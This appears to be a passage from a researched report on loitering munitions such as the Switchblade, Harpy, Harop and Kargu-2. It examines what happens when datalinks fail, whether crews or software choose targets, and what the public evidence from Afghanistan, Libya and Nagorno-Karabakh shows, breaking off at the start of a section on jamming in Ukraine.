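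The effect grows quickly with distance. Open Source Munitions Portal, an online catalog of weapons, lists a reported maximum range of 100 km for SkyStriker. At that distance, an antenna 2 m above the ground loses contact with the munition below about 520 m, which is nearly five seconds before impact in a 45-degree dive at full speed. To abort two seconds before impact, the operator would need a relay closer to the target or an antenna about 90 m up, for example on a hill. With the 2 m antenna, the operator could keep the link until two seconds before impact only out to about 67 km.

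Even at the Switchblade 300's full 10 km range, the Earth's curve would not break the link until the munition was about a meter above the ground. Hills and buildings are the bigger problem, because an operator may well use this weapon to hit a mortar behind a ridge. If a 100 m ridge is directly between the antenna and the target, a munition in a 45-degree dive drops behind it about three seconds before impact. Crews can reduce the problem by placing the antenna better or diving more steeply, although a steeper dive takes longer to pull out of.

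### When the link breaks

A designer has to decide in advance what a munition does when it stops receiving commands. It can fly home, keep circling in case the link recovers, destroy itself, crash, or carry on to a target the operator has already selected.

The best response to a broken link depends on whether the operator had already approved a target. Before approval, circling or flying home is the cautious option, because if the munition attacked, software would be picking the target. The munition can circle only until its battery or fuel runs out, and then it has to come down somewhere. Self-destruction keeps the enemy from capturing the munition, but the warhead goes off wherever the munition is at the time.

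It is harder to decide what the munition should do if the link breaks after the operator has approved an attack. If the munition continues, nobody can abort. If it breaks off whenever it loses the signal, a jammer near the target can stop every attack, and so can terrain that blocks the signal. Few armies would buy such a munition, which would also fail in any dive that ended below the radio horizon. These problems probably push designers toward letting the munition finish an approved attack.

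Makers rarely publish which of these options they have chosen. AeroVironment's 2020 announcement of the Switchblade 600 covers encryption and protection against electronic warfare but not what the munition does after losing its link. Nichols didn't mention this either. The Switchblade's tracking software could presumably finish a dive alone, but that doesn't show that AeroVironment allows it to.

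Army Technology comes closest to an answer for SkyStriker. It writes that the munition can accurately hit targets "while ensuring human oversight", even when GPS and communication are unavailable. An operator can't oversee an attack in progress without communication, but the claim makes sense if the operator approves the target first and the munition then finishes the attack on its camera lock, which would be the "carry on" option. Elbit's own article claims only that SkyStriker works without GPS, and a munition can lose satellite navigation and still have its datalink.

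Israel Defense and Army Technology both describe SkyStriker's return home as an order that the operator gives when there is no authorized target. The order needs a working link, and neither account establishes that the munition flies home by itself when the link fails.

AeroVironment similarly claims in *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) that the onboard vision software in its newest models can detect, classify and track people, vehicles and boats even with degraded communications. It also lists the patented wave-off as a feature of these munitions. Both claims can be true when the communications link is weak, but if the link is lost, the software could keep tracking a person while the operator has no way to call off the munition.

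### The wave-offs in Afghanistan

The best-known evidence that aborts save civilians comes from Afghanistan, where Switchblade operators are said to have waved off more than a dozen attacks. The earliest source for the number appears to be the 2015 C4ISRNET interview with Nichols. He said that "on more than a dozen occasions" the wave-off had prevented civilian casualties that mortars and other weapons without a person in the loop could have caused.

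Nichols is a reasonably good source because he worked for the buyer, not the manufacturer, and had access to reports from the field. In the same interview he described the wave-off as pulling the munition out of its dive, so he probably meant attacks already under way, not cases in which an operator merely withheld approval. If he was right, the feature worked in combat and soldiers were willing to use it. But he had a reason to defend the program, and he declined to discuss specifics or how many munitions the Army had sent. No published incident reports confirm the count.

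Thirteen wave-offs can't be turned into a rate without the number of launches. Special operations units had tested about a dozen Switchblades in Afghanistan in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon to soon deploy pint-sized but lethal Switchblade drones*. Press reports put the Army's first batch, in late 2012, at 75 munitions, and a later report put the total sent by the end of 2014 above 4,000. The larger number looks high, since Moncourtois and Hush count 5,000 built for all customers by 2020. If soldiers had launched 75 munitions, they would have waved off about one in six, and if they had launched 4,000, about one in 300. Nichols also didn't report how often operators tried to abort too late or never noticed the civilians.

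Nichols's comparison with mortars holds only when troops would otherwise have fired a mortar. A mortar crew can't recall a shell, so in those cases a Switchblade that turns away spares people whom a shell would have hit. But Nichols also said that the Switchblade let troops use firepower where the presence of civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. Without a Switchblade, there would have been no attack in those cases, so the wave-off removed a danger that the launch had created. His dozen or so cases may include both kinds, and the interview gives no way to separate them.

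## Who chooses the target in an anti-radiation mode?

IAI's Harpy is the main example of a munition whose software, not its crew, chooses which radar to attack. The company's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

### From launch to dive

Before launch, the crew programs the Harpy with an area to circle in and the radar frequencies to attack. IAI advertises that an army can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The munition launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and circles there while its receiver scans for signals. According to Watts and Bode, it can then home in on a matching signal and destroy the source without immediate supervision.

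A Taiwanese study of the Israeli navy, *以色列海軍之研究*, describes the matching in more detail. The software compares each suspicious signal with a stored library of radar characteristics and goes after the more threatening source. The munition then dives almost vertically, wrecking the antenna and the equipment around it. The study took this from a website about Israeli weapons, so it is weak evidence. But the detail matters because many radars share a frequency band, and a library should distinguish them better than a list of frequencies.

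If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. IAI calls this function "abort attack in case of target shut down". The software aborts without a command from an operator, whereas an operator waves off a Switchblade. The enemy's radar crew can therefore save their equipment by switching it off. A family parking next to the radar would not trigger an abort, because the receiver detects only radio signals.

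The attacker benefits even when the Harpy breaks off, since a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes an old countermeasure in which crews switch their radars on for only a few seconds, before a missile such as the HARM can locate them. A munition that circles for hours can wait for the next transmission.

An early Flight International report on South Korea's purchase of Harpys doesn't fit this account, because it described the munition as able to attack radars that had already switched off. The same article mentions possible future versions with better sensors for "non-radiating targets", which suggests that the first claim was too strong. Alternatively, the early Harpy may have flown on to the radar's last calculated position.

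If no radar transmits, the Harpy flies to a set location and destroys itself before its fuel runs out, according to the study from Taiwan. Crews can instead program the Harpy NG, a 2016 version with longer endurance and a receiver that covers more frequencies, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area.

### An approval up to nine hours old

The table divides the decisions in a Harpy attack between the crew and the software.

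| Decision | Who or what makes it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where to search | Crew | Before launch |
| Which signals count as a target | Crew | Before launch |
| Whether the danger to civilians is acceptable | Crew | Before launch |
| Which radar to attack, and when | Software | During the search |
| Whether to break off | Software, if the radar goes silent | During the dive |

A person has therefore approved attacks on a class of radar in one area for as long as the munition can fly. IAI gives a mission time of up to nine hours, as does *HARPY*, a page from Palladyne AI, an American company that also markets the munition. The original model could circle for only about two hours.

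A Harpy with nine hours of endurance that takes off at six in the morning could strike at three in the afternoon. Atherton's figures for the older model imply a speed of roughly 190 km/h, so the munition needs about an hour to reach an area 200 km away. The approval is therefore about an hour old when the search begins.

A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 km/h can cross a 40 km wide area in an hour, so the radar a Harpy hits may have been somewhere else a few hours earlier. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to destroy any radar that appears, but the launch crew's assessment of the danger to civilians can become outdated. A radar crew may set up beside a village that was far from any military target when the launch crew made its assessment, or refugees may stop on the road next to the radar. The launch crew couldn't have known this, and a Harpy without a camera or datalink cannot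 send them updated information.

A careful commander can reduce this problem by choosing an area where few people live, or by launching just before an air raid so that the munition searches for minutes instead of hours. IAI describes the Harpy as creating "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace", which fits a launch timed to a raid. Public descriptions don't establish whether a crew can set a time limit shorter than the fuel allows.

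The Pentagon never fielded a weapon called LOCAAS, partly because of these risks. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the decision in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) and attack mobile missile launchers that matched a stored library. It passed its tests, but defense officials feared that it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A datalink would have helped, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

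IAI doesn't publish the size of a Harpy search area. A radius of 20 km seems modest for a munition that flies for hours, and a circle that size would cover nearly eight times the area that worried the Pentagon. The comparison makes the Harpy look a little worse than it should, since a guidance radar is probably easier to tell from an ordinary transmitter than a missile launcher is from an ordinary truck.

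### Does the Harop attack radars by itself?

Watts and Bode quote analysts who describe the Harop as attacking "with no human intervention, for example, by homing in on radar signals". IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) instead lists a "man-in-the-loop attack" and an abort function. It lists a daylight and infrared camera but no radar receiver. Watts and Bode's entry also lists only cameras as sensors, although they group the Harop with the anti-radiation weapons.

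IAI's advertising for the Mini Harpy provides a better clue. IAI calls it the world's only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker, and in its brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) promises the combined advantages of the Harop and the Harpy. Neither claim would make sense if the Harop already had both sensors. The "only" is doubtful, since Watts and Bode list both sensors on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but IAI presumably knows which sensors its own munitions carry.

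The analysts may have confused the two munitions, which is easy to do because some writers call the Harop the "Harpy 2". IAI may also have built an unadvertised version with a radar receiver. On the public evidence, though, the Harop probably finds radars with its camera, as it does tanks.

A camera doesn't guarantee that a person picks the target. According to the 2025 brochure, the Harop itself seeks, locates and identifies targets over nine hours while people at the control station supervise. Supervising could mean approving each strike or only watching for a reason to abort. In IAI's older account, the operator selects the target from the video image, which supports the first reading.

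### Adding a datalink and a camera

Around 2000, Flight International reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink and a camera alongside its radar receiver. An army could launch a "squadron" of them into an area and send them updates about possible targets. A ground station or aircraft would set the order of attack.

This would return some of the choice to people, but how much depends on what they send. Someone who ranks missile-guidance radars above search radars has still approved only types of radar. In a report on a $100 million sale to China, Flight International said an operator could assign the Harpy to a particular emitter. The operator would then have selected the target, making the munition semi-autonomous for that attack under the US definitions. But unless the datalink also carried the camera's pictures, the operator would have selected a signal without seeing the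 radar or its surroundings.

It is unclear which armies received this equipment. The report on the Chinese sale described the datalink as part of the latest version. But FlightGlobal, writing after a 2003 contract to upgrade China's Harpys, said the then-current version found and attacked radars by itself and described the datalink as a future improvement. IAI's 2025 brochure for the Harpy mentions neither a datalink nor a camera.

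For the Mini Harpy, which has both sensors, the product page offers a man in the loop or "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". The brochure lists only the man in the loop, "to avoid collateral damage", but also advertises automatic search and engagement of "targets of all types". That is broader than the trade-press description, which limited full autonomy to radars that were transmitting. Whether a person approves a Mini Harpy strike may therefore depend on what the customer bought and which mode the crew selected. IAI gives the Mini Harpy an endurance of 60 to 80 minutes, which limits the time between any approval and the strike.

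Radars that transmit only briefly make it harder for an operator to approve a target. Boaz Levy, then head of IAI's missile division, said the company designed the Mini Harpy for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Few operators could inspect and approve a target that quickly. The munition's camera gives them more time, because once the receiver has pointed it at the source, they can keep watching the vehicle after the signal stops. But tracking software could also use the camera to follow a silent radar without an operator, so switching the radar off would no longer protect its crew.

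### An autonomous weapon, or a homing missile with more time?

In CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Paul Scharre calls the Harpy a "notable exception" to the general absence of autonomous weapons in service. He classes it as autonomous because its crew sends it out to search for radars, whereas a pilot directs a HARM at a radar.

Federico Borsari reaches a different conclusion in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He says an automatic weapon follows fixed rules, while an autonomous one senses its surroundings and adapts. The Harpy can't learn or change its rules, and a person sets its area and frequencies in advance. Borsari therefore considers its behavior predictable, although he accepts that it could still cause collateral damage. On this view, the Harpy resembles the HARM, which also homes in on a radar without help after launch.

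Much of this disagreement is about the word "autonomous". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) distinguishes a person's ability to intervene, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs. By this scheme, the Harpy is a fairly simple machine that performs a grave task, choosing what to attack, with no person in a position to intervene. Borsari argues from the machine's simplicity and Scharre from who selects the target, and both descriptions can be true.

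Predictability is still disputed. A Harpy's crew can predict which signals will trigger an attack, but not which radar will send them, when, or who will be next to it. A HARM arrives within minutes, while its crew's information is still current. Calling the Harpy a homing missile with more time therefore concedes the most important point, because the crew's information goes out of date during that extra time.

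The two weapons can be closer in practice than this suggests. Pilots can fire a HARM toward a place where they expect a radar to appear. A Harpy crew may know that one air-defense battery is in the area, set a small search area around it and launch just before a raid. That crew could argue that it had selected a "specific target group", the Pentagon's phrase for what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack.

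Work's example of such a group is much narrower than the targets of a typical Harpy mission. An American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions over vehicles that the operator has already located, typically within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, and each submunition picks its own vehicle. A Harpy sent into a wide area where the crew knows of no radar doesn't fit that example and meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

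In 2014, Scharre wondered why no other country had a weapon like the Harpy, since the technology was decades old and not very sophisticated. The Pentagon's decision on LOCAAS is part of the reason the United States didn't. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang has since made the Harpy less unusual. Trade reports call it a near copy of the Harpy, though its developer says the resemblance is coincidental. Like the Harpy, it can reportedly resume circling when a radar goes silent. Taiwan planned to have 104 by 2025. Analysts think the Chien Hsiang may be able to attack without an operator, but Watts and Bode treat this only as a possibility.

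### Civilian and friendly radars

The best argument for letting software choose radars as targets is that air-defense radars are military by nature. Unlike a truck, which could belong to a soldier or a farmer, a missile battery's guidance radar has no civilian use, and its signal helps to identify it. Bode and Watts quote the recommendation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that states limit autonomous weapons to "objects that are military objectives by nature", a test that guidance radars seem to meet. Borsari similarly expects autonomous targeting to stay mostly within missions such as this one, where military and civilian targets are easier to tell apart.

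This argument covers only the radar, not whatever is next to it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) points out that when munitions circle over land, the time and place of a strike are uncertain and large numbers of civilians are present.

CAPTOR, an American deep-sea mine, could launch a torpedo at a submarine without human approval. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. A Harpy over land has comparable protection only if its crew chooses an almost empty area and knows where friendly radars are.

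Civilian airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radar, sometimes in the same bands as armed forces. For example, many airport surveillance radars and many military search radars work between 2 and 4 GHz. A munition that checked only the band could confuse them. One that also checked the pattern of pulses should do better, so it would help to know whether the Harpy's library works as the study from Taiwan describes.

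Even a perfect library couldn't resolve every case. Some air-traffic radars also feed a country's air defenses. Whether such a radar is a lawful target depends on how the enemy uses it and how many airliners rely on it that day, and the radar's signal doesn't contain that information.

Friendly radars create a similar problem, because opposing armies often use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both use S-300 air-defense systems, for example. A seeker that could identify the radar model would still be unable to distinguish a friendly radar from an enemy one, so the crew would have to rely on the search area to avoid hitting its own side's radars.

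The HARM has been involved in at least two relevant accidents. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot fired one at a US Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The missile worked as designed and homed in on a transmitting radar, but the pilot was mistaken about whose radar it was. His mistake shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee a correct target, but with a Harpy nobody gets the chance to recognize the radar as friendly.

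In 1999, a HARM that a NATO aircraft fired during the Kosovo war hit a house near Sofia, in Bulgaria, which was not a party to the war. The Harpy returns to circling after it loses a signal, which should make such accidents less likely if the function works and the munition still has fuel.

### Has anyone used this mode?

IAI's Harpy brochure claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" without naming a conflict. The company uses the same words in its Harop brochure, so they are weak evidence of the Harpy's combat record.

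Bode and Watts, citing a 2021 ICRC paper, caution that it is unclear whether armed forces have fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. That caution is reasonable for versions with a datalink, whose operators could assign targets, but harder to apply to the early model. South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997 and had deployed them by the time Flight International reported on the sale. If they had no datalink or camera, as descriptions of the early model suggest, their crews could not approve individual targets. South Korea would then have fielded an autonomous weapon, whether or not it ever fired one in combat.

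In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation listed "Harpy-class loitering munitions" among weapons that militaries have fielded for decades and that can attack without a person triggering each shot. The listing relies on Scharre's earlier work, so it adds no independent evidence, and it describes what the weapons can do, not how crews have used them.

India owns both Harpys and Harops. During its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India said it had struck Pakistani air-defense radars, and Pakistan's military said it had shot down Harops. Even if both statements are accurate, they don't show that any munition chose its own target, since a Harop operator could have found a radar by camera.

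Wreckage could show whether a munition carried a radar receiver, but investigators would also need the mission settings or the crew's testimony to learn who chose the target. The same would be true of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan flew decoy aircraft to make Armenian radars switch on.

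## What do the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh show about who chose the targets?

The public evidence doesn't settle who chose the target in any attack in Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh, although writers often cite these wars as the ones in which loitering munitions began to choose their own targets. For Libya, that claim rests mainly on one paragraph by a UN panel. For Nagorno-Karabakh, there are many videos of strikes but very little evidence of what the operators did.

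### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In the spring of 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

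The Panel didn't identify any particular attack by a Kargu-2. Because of the word "or", the passage would still be accurate if remotely piloted drones had hit most of the convoys. It establishes that someone had programmed the munitions not to need a working datalink, but not that any of them ever attacked without one. Hitoshi Nasu pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the Panel also didn't write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

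Later accounts filled some of these gaps incorrectly. The Panel used the phrase "significant casualties" about Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defense systems, but an article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applied it to his forces. Many accounts also date the attack to March 2020, but the Panel gave 27 March as the day the government announced its offensive and placed the attacks after that without giving a date. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May.

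The sentence about data connectivity could mean at least three things. A crew could have entered coordinates and let the Kargu-2 fly there. STM, the Turkish company that makes it, advertised this in a 2018 video as "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". Or an operator could have marked a truck on the screen and let tracking software finish the dive, with or without a link. In both cases a person would have selected the target or at least its location. The software would have made the choice only if the Kargu-2 searched for trucks or soldiers and attacked whatever it recognized. The word "find" supports this last reading, as does the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems". But the Panel didn't define the label, and its wording may apply it to loitering munitions in general.

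The Kargu-2's range gives some reason to take the claim seriously. STM's product page, *KARGU*, gives a cruising speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), an endurance of 30 minutes and a range of 10 km with an external antenna. If 10 km is the limit of the datalink, the aircraft could fly about 36 km, more than three times as far as its operator could control it. If it chased a truck driving away at 60 km/h, it could catch the truck within the 10 km limit only if the truck started less than about 1.7 km ahead. Without that limit, the head start could be nearly 6 km. An army pursuing a retreating enemy would therefore gain a lot from a munition that didn't need its link. This shows a motive, but the same calculation also suggests that the larger armed drones, which fly much farther, did most of the pursuing.

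### How much the Panel could know

The Panel cited confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, its own work and social media commentary for this part of the report. It didn't say which of them supported the sentence about programming. Turkey, which the Panel held responsible for supplying the Kargu-2, gave no detailed answers to the Panel's questions about arms shipments.

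A French article on the website Theatrum Belli argues that the Panel worked mostly at a distance, because of the fighting and the pandemic, and couldn't have established autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. The objection is strong but not decisive, because "programmed" describes how somebody set up the weapon, and a soldier or adviser who had done so could have told the Panel. Interception wouldn't settle the question either, since a munition flying to coordinates that a person had entered could also be radio-silent.

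Jamming may have been a reason to do without a link, but the Panel didn't suggest this. The jamming it described came from the government's side, which used the Turkish Koral system against Haftar's drones. But the Panel's table for Haftar's side includes a commercially available anti-drone gun, identified a week before the offensive. Such guns usually work by jamming, so Haftar's troops may have been able to break a Kargu-2's link, though the Panel reported no case in which they did.

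Another munition in Libya, the IAI Harpy, may have given software a better opportunity to choose a target. The Panel lists one among the government side's equipment, identified on 6 April 2020, but names no supplier. The Harpy searches for radars by itself, and Haftar's Pantsir batteries had radars. But the Panel mentions no Harpy strike in its account of the fighting, and people often confuse the Harpy with the Harop.

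Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare whom The Verge interviewed, thought the Panel's text "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that rockets and howitzers in the same battle made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's position fits the evidence better. The Panel had sources that outsiders can't check, so its claim deserves some weight, but the claim is about what the weapon could do and doesn't show that it chose its own targets in a particular attack.

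### The maker's changing descriptions

STM advertised the Kargu-2's autonomy before the Panel's report. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) reproduces company text listing "both autonomous and manual modes", with a vehicle and a person as examples of targets. A copy in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), from eight months after the Libyan offensive began, still lists both modes but omits the examples.

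After the report became news in mid-2021, STM changed its description. Bode and Watts document that the company began to write that the operator fully performs the strike, and that in a press release that July it described the munition's autonomy as limited "to navigational purposes only". STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select a target and attack "[u]nless an operator pushes the button". A spokesperson later called the information in the report "speculative, unverified".

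The chief executive also said that the software helps in "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". This narrows the denial, because if the onboard software can tell a person from a vehicle, the main difference between a semi-autonomous Kargu-2 and an autonomous one may be whether the program waits for the operator to press the button. STM says it always waits, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of this.

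Bode and Watts think STM changed its language but probably not the technology. Given the timing, that is the most likely explanation, but it doesn't show which description was true. STM had a reason to exaggerate the feature in 2018, when it was seeking buyers, and to play it down in 2021, when it was accused of building a killer robot. It could also have removed or locked a mode in a software update, which would leave no visible trace on the aircraft.

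More recently, STM has again made stronger claims about autonomy. For a 2025 arms fair, STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus detecting a mock vehicle and a group of people. The swarm "automatically splits", with three munitions diving at the people and three at the vehicle. On its product page, STM advertises swarms that classify objects and prioritize targets, but still promises that the operator fully performs the strike. STM's chief executive called a new version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but STM reported that it dived "[u]nder operator control" in the field test. The product page is also carelessly written, giving the Kargu a maximum dive speed of about 150 km per second, presumably a slip for km/h.

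WB Group, which makes the Polish Warmate, another loitering munition found in Libya, writes that the operator "has full control and bears full responsibility". For the larger Warmate 2, it advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode", which Bode and Watts take as a sign that some versions can operate autonomously. But that phrase can mislead without the words that follow it, "on selected targets", and the advertised method is video tracking. This sounds like the lock-on that Elbit advertises for SkyStriker, so WB Group's two statements are probably compatible. The evidence for the Warmate in Libya is a photograph of a dismantled fuselage, which doesn't show whether or how it was used in combat, and the UN Panel couldn't identify its supplier or user.

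### The bus in 2016

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan, for four days in April 2016. Armenia said an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying volunteers toward the front and killed seven of them. Video from the time showed an aircraft with the Harop's distinctive shape flying.

Such footage can identify the munition, but the operator and the control station are many kilometers away and out of frame. From the road, a Harop diving at a bus looks the same whether an operator is steering it, it is following a lock, or its software picked out the bus. Footage of the dive also can't show whether the operator tried to abort.

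The simplest explanation is that a person chose the bus, perhaps after another source had reported that it was carrying fighters. A bus doesn't emit radar signals, so the radar-homing mode that some analysts attribute to the Harop is a very unlikely explanation. IAI says an operator picks the target from live video, and there is no good evidence that the Harop of 2016 could recognize a bus by itself.

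If a human operator chose the bus as the target, what the operator knew is important. On a small screen, a bus full of volunteers looks like a bus full of villagers. The operator may have had intelligence about the passengers, may have assumed that any bus on that road served the army, or may not have looked for long. A human decision would make this strike an ordinary case of semi-autonomous use, but it would not show that the operator decided carefully.

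### The operators who reportedly refused

In August 2017, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a complaint to Israel's defense ministry about Aeronautics, which makes the Orbiter 1K, a small loitering munition. According to the complaint, a company team had gone to Azerbaijan to complete a sale, and the customer asked for a demonstration against a manned Armenian position. The team's two operators refused. Two company representatives senior to them then reportedly flew the munition themselves and missed because they had less experience with it. Aeronautics denied ever carrying out a demonstration against live targets.

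The defense ministry suspended the company's permission to export the munition to the customer. In 2018, Israeli prosecutors announced that they intended to bring charges, subject to a hearing, for offenses that included breaking the export-control law. Charges reportedly followed, but a gag order kept many details out of the press. No published judgment appears to have established who flew the munition or who gave the order. The proceedings show that prosecutors took the complaint seriously, but the public account of the refusal remains an allegation.

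If the story is true, it shows that operators can exercise some control by refusing to attack. Somebody had to arm and direct the munition, so two operators who thought the attack was wrong could refuse. If a munition picks its own targets, its crew has no such chance after launch. But the refusal only delayed the attack, because other people could use the same controls. The managers' lack of skill reportedly did more to protect the Armenian soldiers than the operators' refusal did. Automatic tracking would remove that protection too, because it makes a munition easier for a beginner to fly.

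### The 2020 war

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a much larger scale in the war of 27 September to 10 November 2020. Bode and Watts give estimates of its stocks:

| Munition | Years of purchase | Estimated stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harop | 2014–2016 | 50 |
| Orbiter 1K | 2016–2019 | 80 |
| SkyStriker | 2016–2019 | 100 |

Azerbaijan also made SkyStrikers itself, so the total of 230 may be too low. It is unclear how many of them it launched. Armenia had its own loitering munitions, which seem to have achieved little, and no technical details about them are public.

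Each munition can strike only once, so these estimates roughly limit how much damage the munitions could have done. Bode and Watts report that 4,000 Armenian soldiers were killed and expect that drones and loitering munitions killed some of them. Even if Azerbaijan had launched all 230 munitions, each would have had to kill about 17 people to account for every death. Artillery, infantry and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable drone that drops guided bombs, must have caused most of the deaths.

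It is rarely possible to attribute a particular loss to a loitering munition. Images have been used to credit Azerbaijan's loitering munitions with destroying tanks, artillery, air-defense systems, radars and trucks, but Bayraktar drones and drone-directed artillery destroyed many of the same kinds of vehicle. A burned-out launcher doesn't show which weapon hit it, and fragments that identify a SkyStriker don't show which mode its crew had selected. Azerbaijan's defense ministry published strike videos daily and showed them on large screens in the capital, Baku. It chose the clips for publicity, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks failed, hit the wrong object or were aborted.

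Azerbaijan also sent old Soviet An-2 biplanes, apparently converted to fly without a pilot, toward Armenian lines. Armenian crews who switched on their radars or opened fire revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan could then attack them. This tactic would work very well with a munition that homes in on radar by itself, such as the Harpy, because the decoy would make the radar transmit while the munition was overhead. But Azerbaijan's listed stocks include no Harpy, and the Harop probably finds its targets by camera. The An-2 flights therefore show that people planned the attacks on air defenses with some care, but they are not evidence that software chose the radars.

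### Did jamming push the munitions toward autonomy?

Some commentators conclude from the 2020 war that armies need munitions that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the datalink. Atherton makes a related point in Brookings, writing that requiring direct human control makes a munition less useful where communications fail. The reasoning is sound, but this war would support it only if Armenian jammers had broken the links of loitering munitions and the munitions had attacked anyway.

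The evidence for the first step is thin. Armenia had some Russian-made jamming equipment, and analysts have credited it, or Russian forces stationed in Armenia, with briefly disrupting Azerbaijani drones. These accounts mostly concern the Bayraktar and scouting drones, and much of the detail comes from officials with an interest in the story. They don't establish how many loitering munitions lost their links, if any did. Azerbaijani drones went on destroying Armenian equipment until the ceasefire, so any disruption was temporary or local.

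The second step seems to be undocumented. No public account identifies a Harop, Orbiter 1K or SkyStriker that lost its link to jamming in 2020 and then completed its attack. Some published clips come from the munition's own camera and run almost to impact. That video must have reached a recorder on the ground, since the explosion would normally destroy any recording on board, so the link from the munition to the ground was still working. This doesn't prove that commands could still reach the munition, because a jammer that attacks its receiver might block them while leaving the video intact.

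The clips are also a biased sample. A munition that lost its link and then hit a tank would have sent back no video of the hit, so Azerbaijan would have had no footage from the munition to publish. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

The public evidence from the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh neither supports nor refutes the claim that jamming led to autonomy in loitering munitions. Azerbaijan had bought these munitions by 2019, and a six-week war left little time to redesign them, so Armenian jamming during the war didn't cause whatever autonomy they had in 2020. Jamming could have influenced what Azerbaijan and other armies ordered afterward, but showing this would take procurement documents or a change in a particular product.

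### What would prove who chose the target

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The same is true of most munitions with both a camera and recognition software. Wreckage rarely shows which mode was used, because the difference may be a single software setting.

The best evidence of who chose a target would be the ground control station's record, if the maker designed the station to keep one. The record should contain the mission file that the crew loaded before launch and the time of every command and every break in the link, and it would differ for each kind of attack.

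| How the attack ran | Record with a working link | Record if the link broke early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator steered by hand | Steering commands until just before impact | Commands stop, and the munition can't finish the attack this way |
| Operator approved, software steered | A marked target and an approval, then the dive | Approval present if it came before the break |
| Crew entered coordinates | Coordinates in the mission file | Coordinates still in the mission file |
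| Software picked the target | A search area and target profile, then a detection and a dive with no approval | A search area and target profile, then nothing |

The last row is the one that matters in the Libyan case, and it has the weakest evidence. Once the link is gone, the ground station receives nothing, so investigators can't tell from its log whether the munition found a truck, crashed or destroyed itself. They would need the munition's memory, which the warhead usually destroys, or an unexploded example. Failing that, they could examine the software version and settings the crew used and test whether a munition with those settings attacks without approval. The test would establish what the munition could do, which is all the Panel's sentence describes. To link the munition to a particular strike, investigators would need the time and place of impact, and preferably the crew's testimony.

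Even a complete log can record only that an operator pressed "approve" 1.5 seconds after the software drew a box around a vehicle, not whether the operator had really looked. The saved video would help, because it shows what was on the screen and for how long. But armies and manufacturers hold all of this material, and investigators would also have to check that nobody had edited it. In Libya, the Panel couldn't even get detailed answers about shipments, which are much less sensitive than strike records.

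## What can the operator still control once the munition guides itself to the target?

After handing the dive over to onboard software, the operator can still abort it for as long as the datalink works. Once the link breaks, the operator can no longer intervene, and the only human control over the strike is the earlier choice of which object to mark and when to let the software take over. In Ukraine, the link often breaks before impact.

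### Which signals jamming breaks

A jammer floods a drone's radio frequencies with noise, which can block three signals. If commands stop arriving, the operator may still see the target but can't steer or abort. If the video stops, the operator can still send commands but has no picture to base them on. If satellite navigation fails, a weapon that flies to coordinates can't find them. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that Ukrainian jamming has sent Russian satellite-guided glide bombs up to a kilometer off course.

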